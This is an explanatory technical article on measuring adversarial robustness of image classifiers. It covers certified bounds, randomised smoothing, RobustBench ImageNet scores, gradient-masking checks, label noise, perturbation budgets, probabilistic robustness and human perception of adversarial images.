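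For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, the certified accuracy was 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies within this 0.64-point range, and no future attack can reduce the measured accuracy below 93.32%. The two bounds are usually much further apart for large networks. A network can have low certified accuracy and still be hard to fool, because a proof can fail even when no harmful perturbation exists.

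On ImageNet, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has probability $p > 0.5$, no perturbation shorter than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, the guaranteed length $r$ is about 0.5. Because $p$ has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with a stated high probability, such as 99.9%. It applies to the whole voting procedure and not to the network on its own.

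Cohen and colleagues certified 49% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of length up to 0.5. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by removing the noise with an image generator before classification. The usual 4/255 rule allows a length of up to 6.1, but a length of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, allows a change of only about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The certificates therefore provide almost no information about robustness to the usual ImageNet attack, and they can't be compared directly with the lower accuracies reported under attack.

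Certificates also depend on correct software. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for proving robustness.

### How to check a claimed figure

The attacker's goal matters as much as the budget. The 27.9% for adversarial logit pairing came from targeted attacks, which are a weaker test of a defence than attacks that succeed with any wrong class. Papers can also define the robustness score differently. Hesse and colleagues report the geometric mean of the accuracies under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy. A network with 80% clean accuracy, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD would score 0.25, although its robust accuracy is at most 10%.

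A convincing test shows that more attack steps and restarts no longer lower the accuracy. It includes at least one attack that does not use gradients, and it counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Reporting accuracy against only the strongest single attack overstates robustness, because different attacks fool the network on different images.

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest masked gradients:

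- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random changes fool the network where a gradient-based attack fails.
- A much larger budget hardly lowers the accuracy.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

The defence that turned colour values into ones and zeros showed the second of these signs in its developers' own results. Perturbations copied from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the network cut it only to 80%. The last sign is easy to test with a budget of half the brightness range, which lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle. A network without random components must give the same answer for all of them, which is right for only 0.1% of the ImageNet validation images.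 A higher measured accuracy proves that the attack is failing. But passing all five checks does not rule out masking.

The best evidence of robustness comes from an adaptive attack run on the released weights by people who did not build the defence. Without one, an AutoAttack result is reasonably trustworthy for an adversarially trained network with no random or preprocessing steps, since later tests have seldom lowered the robust accuracy of such networks by more than a few points. For any other defence, robust accuracy well above that of adversarial training is more likely to reflect a weak attack than a robust network.

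## What do current ImageNet robustness scores show?

The strongest networks on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, correctly classify about 79% of unaltered ImageNet images, and about 60% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 4/255. Under the same attack, the best convolutional network scores about one point lower, and an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 falls from 77% to zero. Networks have made real progress on this test, but their scores do not reliably predict accuracy under larger changes, other kinds of change or random noise.

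### How RobustBench scores a network

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. On ImageNet, it uses 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images and lets the attack change each colour value by at most 4/255. The attack succeeds if the network predicts any class other than the original label.

*RobustBench*, a copy of the project's documentation in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, lists three conditions for entry. The gradient with respect to the pixels must generally be nonzero, which excludes defences that round colour values. The network must always give the same output for the same image, which excludes random resizing. It must also not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules make AutoAttack's results more dependable, but they limit the leaderboard to part of the research on defences.

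The table shows ten of the 30 ImageNet entries. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MIMIR pretraining (transformer) | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% | 75% |
| MixedNUTS (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined) | 2024 | 81.48% | 58.50% | 72% |
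| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% | 75% |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 (convolutional) | 2023 | 73.44% | 48.94% | 67% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (convolutional) | 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, fast training | 2020 | 55.62% | 26.24% | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 2020 | 52.92% | 25.32% | 48% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | – | 76.52% | 0.00% | 0% |

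The first two networks differ by six images out of 5,000, so their order means little. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest models on RobustBench dated from 2024. The leaderboard therefore may not show the best robustness now possible.

One entry near the top, the Swin-L version of MeanSparse, has two different reported scores. MeanSparse modifies a network after training. The documentation lists this version at 58.92%, which is 0.6 points below the plain Swin-L, while Bunzel gives 62.12%, which is 2.6 points above it. Neither source explains the discrepancy, but a stronger attack on the modified network could account for the lower score.

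### The same weights on different images

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four adversarially trained networks on a single random sample of 1,000 validation images, again with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | After 100 steps of PGD | After AutoAttack | Correct answers that survive |
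|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 59% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 86.6 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 78% |

The same ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L weights have higher robust accuracy on the 1,000 images here than on RobustBench's 5,000. ConvNeXt-L scores 60.1% instead of 58.5%, and Swin-L scores 62.3% instead of 59.6%. Both differences are smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that chance alone can produce between independent samples of these sizes, at 95% confidence. The 1,000 images were probably a little easier, because clean accuracy was also 0.8 points higher for both networks.

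A difference of this size can change a ranking. Swin-L beats ConvNeXt-L on both sets of images, by 2.2 points on the smaller sample and 1.1 on the larger. But someone who compared ConvNeXt-L's 60.1% with the leaderboard's best score of 59.68% would conclude that a convolutional network was ahead.

The choice of attack also affects the comparison. AutoAttack lowers ResNet-101's accuracy by 4.3 points more than PGD does, but ConvNeXt-L's by only 1.6. With PGD alone, the gap between the two networks would have been 15 points instead of 18.

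### How wrong labels enter both scores

Robust accuracy counts only images that the network also classifies correctly without the attack, so dividing it by accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. That share is 59% for ResNet-101 and 76% for ConvNeXt-L.

All these scores use the original labels, about 12% of which ReImageNet's annotators rejected. If a network names the object correctly but the label is wrong, the image counts as an error in both clean and robust accuracy. Let $w$ be the share of wrong labels, $R_c$ the robust accuracy on correctly labelled images, and $R_w$ the share of wrongly labelled images on which the network predicts the wrong label and keeps predicting it under attack. The reported score is

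$$R = (1-w)\,R_c + w\,R_w.$$

If $w = 0.12$ and ConvNeXt-L never matches a wrong label, its robust accuracy on correctly labelled images would be $60.1/0.88 \approx 68.3\%$, and its clean accuracy on them would be 89.5%. Both numbers rise by the same factor, so robust accuracy is still 76% of clean accuracy.

In practice, networks match some wrong labels because the training labels have similar flaws. If ConvNeXt-L matched 30% of the wrong labels on clean images and 15% under attack, its accuracies on correctly labelled images would be about 85.5% and 66.3%, a ratio of 78%. These match rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that wrong labels distort the ratio much less than they distort either accuracy.

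Photographs of several objects cause a different problem. If a photograph labeled "desk" shows both a desk and a monitor, an attack that changes the network's answer from "desk" to "monitor" counts as a success, although "monitor" is also right. ReImageNet accepts more than one class for a third of the validation images, so counting such attacks as successes could lower robust accuracy noticeably.

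Applying the new labels to already attacked images would not correct the scores fairly. AutoAttack stops working on an image once the prediction differs from the original label. If it stopped at "monitor" and the new labels accepted "monitor", the image would count as robust, even though a longer search might have reached "strawberry". A fair test would rerun the attack and require it to reach a class that is not in the picture.

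### What raised the scores

ConvNeXt-L's 18-point lead over ResNet-101 cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because ConvNeXt-L also has more than four times as many weights and was trained for 300 passes over the data with a newer optimiser and stronger augmentation. ResNet-101 was trained with a shorter, simpler recipe. Comparing leaderboard entries that share more of these features helps separate the causes.

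The training recipe can greatly affect robust accuracy. The documentation lists Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L, at 38.30% robust accuracy with a 2022 recipe and 56.16% with a 2023 recipe. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so the newer recipe mainly improved resistance to the attack.

Larger networks are also more robust. Singh and colleagues' 2023 entries include four sizes of ConvNeXt, each with a modified convolutional first stage. From smallest to largest, their robust accuracy is 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%. This is a total gain of 8.2 points, compared with 4.3 points for clean accuracy.

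The choice between convolutional networks and transformers has a much smaller effect, and neither type has a clear advantage. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 entries, the transformer Swin-L leads the convolutional ConvNeXt-L by 1.1 points, and Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 0.3. In Singh and colleagues' entries, ConvNeXt-B leads the transformer ViT-B by 1.5 points.

Smaller design choices can matter in some kinds of training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained networks without any adversarial images. They instead added a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If $g$ is that gradient, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. The attacker does best by moving every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, so

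$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Penalising the sum of the absolute gradients limits how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. A Swin-B trained with this penalty reached 51.58% robust accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, and each training step took 63% as long as in adversarial training.

The method works well only if the network's activation function, which transforms the output of each unit, is smooth. Older convolutional networks usually use ReLU, which has a sharp corner because it replaces negative values with zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth functions in a ResNet-50 and retrained it. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version lost much of its clean accuracy and gained little robustness, while a smooth version came close to the results of adversarial training. Smooth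 functions also help adversarial training, but earlier work found only small gains.

Extra data explains little of the spread on this leaderboard, since Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries as using no additional training data. Special pretraining also shows no clear benefit there. MIMIR pretrains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. Compared with Liu and colleagues' entries, its Swin-L scores 0.1 points higher under attack and its Swin-B 0.3 points lower.

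### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel reports that robust networks lose an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. This figure may be slightly too low, because one of the 30 robust networks appears to be RobustBench's undefended ResNet-50. The reported average clean accuracy of 73.12% matches the leaderboard only if that network is included. Its inclusion would also explain why one "robust" network beats its baseline, by 0.39 points. Without it, the other 29 lose an average of about 8.8 points.

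Clean accuracy drops by 20.5 points for the ResNet-50 with fast adversarial training and by 12.1 points for the better ResNet-50 from 2020. Both figures use the older V1 baseline. Against the newer V2 baseline, the drop for the 2020 network is about 17 points.

Newer networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images when they are adversarially trained. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scores 6.4 points below PyTorch's ordinarily trained version. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiment, Swin-B scored 84.19% with ordinary training and 77.20% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.0 points that raised its error rate by nearly half, from 15.8% to 22.8%.

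Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share $q$ of images are attacked at 4/255 and every error is equally costly. Ordinary training gives no correct answers on the attacked images, so the two versions of Swin-B are equally accurate when

$$84.19\,(1-q) = 77.20\,(1-q) + 56.12\,q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.11$. The adversarially trained version makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 11% of images are attacked. If an error under attack costs much more than an ordinary error, a far smaller share would justify the loss.

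MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. It has the highest clean accuracy on the leaderboard, 81.48%, and its robust accuracy is only about one point below the best. However, it has to run two large networks on each image.

### Smaller and larger budgets

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their versions of Swin-B with AutoAttack at three budgets.

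| Budget per colour value | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| 1/255 | 0.00% | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 0.00% | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 51.58% | 56.12% |

Changing each colour value by at most one brightness level (1/255) fools the ordinary network on every image. The adversarially trained network loses roughly five points of accuracy for each additional level, so its accuracy falls by 11 points when the limit rises from 2/255 to 4/255. Training with the gradient penalty gives slightly higher accuracy than adversarial training on clean images, but 4.5 points lower accuracy at 4/255.

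The researchers also ran PGD with budgets up to 32/255. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero for both methods as the budget grew, as it should. At budgets just below 12/255, the gradient-penalised network still classified roughly 10% or more of images correctly. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, so the true figure is probably lower.

Scionis and colleagues compared ten robust ImageNet networks at a range of budgets for each colour value, and every network moved at least two places in the ranking. They found only one pair that changed order above 4/255, so most of the movement presumably came at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence. The pair was a network trained with the gradient penalty and an adversarially trained one. The gradient-penalised network is well ahead at 4/255 on RobustBench, which suggests that it falls behind at larger budgets.

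To avoid choosing one budget, Scionis and colleagues propose a score called the Defense Optimality Index. Let $d_f(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation found that fools network $f$ on image $x$, or zero if the network is already wrong. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget equals the average of $d_f(x)$, so the index can be written as

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_x d_f(x)}{\sum_x \max_{g} d_g(x)},$$

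where the maximum covers all the networks in the comparison. If fooling a network takes a change of 6/255 on average, and the most resistant network for each image requires 8/255 on average, the index is 0.75.

The index removes the arbitrary choice of budget but discards information users may need. Suppose fooling one network takes a change of 6/255 on every image, while another network already misclassifies half the images and fooling it on the rest takes 12/255. The two networks have the same index, but their robust accuracies at 4/255 are 100% and 50%. The index also depends on which other networks are in the comparison. The full curve of accuracy against budget avoids both problems.

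### Other norms and unfamiliar changes

RobustBench's ImageNet networks are trained to resist small changes to all colour values at once, but other rules allow very different perturbations. The $\ell_1$ rule limits the sum of all changes. Scionis and colleagues use a limit of 40 for ImageNet, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker could spread this total evenly over all 150,528 values, changing each by less than a tenth of one brightness level, or move 40 values across their entire range. The 4/255 rule allows only much smaller changes to any single value, so a network's score at 4/255 does not measure its resistance to concentrated changes.

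*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested how well robustness carries over to changes not used in training. The study adapted 40 pretrained networks to six tasks with few training images and trained them against perturbations of up to 4/255 per colour value. It then tested them with two other kinds of limit, limiting the perturbation's length to 2 or its total change to 75, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow.

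Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, although transformers have become more popular. Networks that had already had adversarial training were clearly best only when the researchers allowed little computation for adapting them. This suggests that pretraining matters more for practical robustness than the ImageNet leaderboard indicates. The tasks were small and the networks had at most about 90 million weights, so the result may not hold for the largest ImageNet networks.

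Adversarial training gives little protection against ordinary image damage. Ecosyste.ms lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 with an accuracy of 36.1% on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with simulated noise, blur and weather. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39.5%. The two networks keep almost the same share of their accuracy on clean images, 53% and 51% respectively. Models designed to handle these corruptions do much better, and one ResNet-50 reaches 53.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

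*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on more visible changes, including coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, corruptions and artistic renditions. It measured the failure rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The fitted line predicts a failure rate of about 36% for models trained on 1.3 million images and 23% for those trained on 22 billion. Each tenfold increase in data lowered the failure rate by about 3 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13.

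Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these trends do not fully separate the effects of model size and training data. The results also cannot be compared with AutoAttack scores, because the researchers did not limit the size of the changes or use the networks' gradients to find the most harmful change to each image. In another experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on images with geometric masks. The networks learned to resist masks with new shapes but not masks with new colours.

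### Worst-case and random perturbations

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the attack finds a single harmful perturbation, however rare such perturbations are. Probabilistic robustness measures how often the network stays correct when the perturbation is random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an image $x$ with label $y$ as

$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

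where $\delta$ is random noise of size at most $\gamma$.

A simple approximation shows why the two measures can differ so much. Suppose the loss has a gradient of the same size $a$ at each of $d$ colour values, and each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\varepsilon a d$, because every change raises it. With uniform random noise of the same maximum size, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is $\varepsilon a\sqrt{d/3}$. The worst case is therefore $\sqrt{3d}$ times larger, or about 670 times for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values.

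PRBench compares 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with an AutoAttack budget of 8/255. "Answers kept" is the average chance that an initially correct answer stays correct under uniform noise. The "right overall" columns multiply this by clean accuracy, so they don't count images that the model classifies correctly only after noise is added.

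| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Answers kept, noise to 8/255 | Right overall | Answers kept, noise to 31/255 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

The ordinary network misclassifies every image under AutoAttack but keeps nearly 98% of its correct answers under random noise of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness with little or no extra effort, and suggest there may be limited practical need for separate methods to improve it.

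That conclusion depends on counting only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. With noise up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network is right on about 84% of all images, compared with 93% for the ordinary one, because its greater stability does not make up for its lower accuracy on clean images. With noise up to 31/255, the adversarially trained network has a clear advantage. For mild random noise without an attacker, training on noise gives higher accuracy than adversarial training and takes 3 seconds per pass through the training images instead of 30.

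PRBench also reports how many images have at least a 99% chance of staying correctly classified, but it estimates this chance from only 100 random perturbations per image. An image with a true failure rate of 3% would pass about a fifth of the time, by showing at most one failure. The benchmark includes TinyImageNet and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, but not the full 1,000 classes, so its results cannot be compared directly with the RobustBench scores for the same networks.

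## How do people compare with classifiers on adversarial images?

People seldom change their answer when a perturbation comes from an ordinarily trained network, although the same perturbation almost always fools the network. Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people far more, and large ones change most people's answers. On CIFAR-10, people also failed on about a third of the attacked images that the most robust network missed. No published study appears to have measured human accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of 4/255, so nobody knows how far a robust accuracy of 60% is from human performance.

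### Does a small change keep the right answer?

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if the original label still describes the altered image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the assumption explicit. If $O(x)$ is the class that people see in image $x$, then

$$O(x+\delta) = O(x) \quad \text{for every allowed perturbation } \delta.$$

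A network can also make the opposite of the usual mistake and keep its answer when the picture has changed to show something else. Tramèr and colleagues produced such pictures from MNIST's handwritten digits. For each image, they found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and made the original look more like it. With changes of up to 0.4 of the brightness range, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new digit for 37% of these images. The same level of agreement was reached for 88% of the images that one of the researchers altered by hand.

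The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% for changes of this size. On the automatically altered digits, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's answers only 63%. On the hand-made ones, they matched people's answers 12% of the time. The certificates were correct, but on many images they guaranteed an answer that people considered wrong.

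A change of 0.4 is about 25 times as large as 4/255, so these results do not show that the assumption fails on ImageNet. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10.

People notice smaller changes than these. Participants in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recognised images as altered more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. But a person who notices that a photograph of a dog has been altered can still recognise the dog.

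### Brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images designed to fool networks also fool people. They computed each perturbation on ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of vision. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed colour values by 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget.

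Any visible noise might cause errors by hiding detail, so the researchers also added the same perturbations flipped upside down. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright perturbations, by four to nine percentage points according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which also reports this experiment.

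In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues argued that they had fooled people without changing the pictures' true classes, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. They supported this mainly by inviting readers to look at examples. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% in the comparison condition, so a small effect remained without time pressure. The researchers could not rule out that the perturbations had covered useful details.

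### Why a biased choice differs from being fooled

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The researchers had perturbed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

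With perturbations of 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack was designed to favour on 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. This small effect was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. A network not used to create the perturbations selected the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

Both pictures in this experiment show an omelette, so neither choice is a mistake. Because the pictures share nearly all their visible content, even a very weak influence can affect which one people choose. When people had to classify a single perturbed image, they made few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

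The 52% rate at which people chose the more cat-like of two copies is almost no guide to how often they misclassify attacked images. In a simple model, a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies randomly from one look to the next. The two copies then need to differ by only about 0.07 standard deviations of this variation to produce the 52% rate. If the same person would mistake an unaltered omelette for a cat 1% of the time, a shift of that size would raise the error rate to about 1.2%.

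*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict which label a network will give to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. It attributes much of the agreement to the small number of answer choices, which let people guess the network's label from colour and other superficial features. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

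Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks and transformers. Both kinds biased people's choices. When people compared the two directly at 16/255, they more often chose the transformers' versions as examples of the target class. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the original photograph more closely.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

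Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training against perturbations of length 1, 3 or 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

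About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category when images had perturbations of length 30 generated using the network trained on perturbations of length 3. In targeted attacks, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations generated using the ordinary network barely affected people's answers.

Other tests ruled out poor image quality and short viewing as explanations. In the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the human error rate was 13.4% with random noise of length up to 30, close to the 11.6% for clean images. The effect of the robust networks' perturbations changed little when viewing times rose to 800 milliseconds.

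These results suggest that an ordinary network relies on patterns that people ignore, so an attack can change its answer without changing anything a person would use to identify the object. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to these patterns, so an attack has to add or remove features that also matter to people, such as fur or the outline of a beak.

To compare people and networks more fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested both on images perturbed using a separately trained network. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large as the robust network did to err at the same rate. The ordinary network was far more sensitive than either.

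Perturbations of length 30 are much larger than the usual ImageNet attack allows. That attack changes each colour value by at most 4/255, so its perturbations can be no longer than 6.1 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A length of 30, spread evenly over the same image, changes every colour value by about 20/255. Even with the most effective guide network, people chose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time only once the length reached about 9. This suggests that few perturbations within 4/255 would steer people to a chosen category, but a better guide network might find more of them.

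### People on the CIFAR-10 images that a robust network missed

On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated why the best robust accuracy there was only about 71% when clean accuracy was close to 100%. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images. From the results they estimated how the loss $L$ depends on the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$. For generated images of ideal quality, the formula is

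$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants. Doubling the number of weights reduces the first term by about 15%. The last term stays the same however large the network and its training set become. The researchers also fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy under attack:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 125.75\% - 74.96\% \times L.$$

At a loss of 0.48 the formula gives 89.8%, so it predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, though this is a long extrapolation. It also predicts that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, whereas training the study's best network took a little over $10^{21}$. The team used its formulas to help choose that network's size and training set, and the network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

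Three members of the team then classified the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. They chose among CIFAR-10's ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. On average, they named the original class for about 64% of the images. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. GPT-4, which the team used as a fourth labeller, named the original class for 44% of them.

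The team called an image invalid if at most one of its four labellers chose the original class, and none did so with high confidence. There were 727 invalid images. Some had no clearly recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
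|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated upper limit for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures assume that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody tested. They also come from attacks designed to fool the network rather than people. Both choices make the estimates too high. But people also made some errors on the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The human estimate of 90.46% and the predicted limit of 89.8% are both uncertain, so the close match between them may be a coincidence.

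The team looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise the network's score. Some perturbations may also make a horse look like a dog to people while the network still classifies it as a horse, and the standard score counts that classification as correct.

### Is 100% the right target?

Suppose that for a share $v$ of the test images, some allowed perturbation changes the class that people see. A network that always agrees with people must then change its answer on those images too, and the test counts this as an error. Its robust accuracy can be at most

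$$R \le 1 - v.$$

If only these 727 images were invalid, the limit on CIFAR-10 would be 92.7%. The true limit could be lower, because the attack stopped once it had fooled one network and did not search for changes that would affect people's answers. A network could still score 100% by keeping the original answer when the image no longer looks like that object, but it would then be less like a person. The certified MNIST network kept the original answer in such cases.

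These CIFAR-10 numbers do not transfer to ImageNet. The usual ImageNet budget is half as large, which leaves less room to change what people see. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, against 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, so an attack can coordinate many more small changes. ImageNet also has many similar classes, and a change too small to turn a dog into a frog might still turn one terrier into another. The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, because an attack on a less robust network can succeed without adding anything that people recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues say the effect on other benchmarks needs further study.

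Evidence from other tests at 8/255 is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw attacked images with a short list of classes and agreed with the answer the attacker intended. A short list can push people towards that answer.

### Images that make robust networks disagree

A network can resist small changes to photographs and still classify other pictures very differently from people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed a way to look for such differences by generating images that two networks classify differently and asking people what the images show. Because the networks disagree, at least one must also disagree with people on each image. Unlike adversarial perturbation, this method doesn't need an original photograph or the assumption that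 its label remains correct after the change.

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues applied this idea to the four adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy they report: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. They used an image generator that had learned from ImageNet, so that the pictures would contain object-like forms. A search program adjusted the generator's input until one network confidently saw one class, such as "lion", and another network saw a different one, such as "race car". Among the results, the team preferred images with a high value of

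$$C(x) = \min\{p_1(\text{lion} \mid x),\; p_2(\text{race car} \mid x)\},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. The score is high only when both networks are confident.

Eight classes, six pairs of networks and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image. They had no time limit, chose between the two classes the networks had given, and rated their confidence.

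Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made to get different classifications from it and another network. Individual people matched the majority choice of the others who saw the same image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the networks matched people's choices about 50% of the time.

Part of this result follows from how the team selected the images. The two networks always give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. Each network was a target for the same number of images. The four networks' average agreement with people therefore had to be about 50%, whatever people answered.

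In the experiment, none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, although the test could have revealed a closer match. In a simulation in which people shared one network's preferences, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real experiment, the split between any two networks was never more uneven than 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

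When confidence was taken into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, scoring 0.10 (ResNet-101) and 0.15 (ConvNeXt-L) on a scale from −1 to 1. The transformers scored lower, and their values could be due to chance, but the differences between the networks were too small to show that convolutional networks are closer to people.

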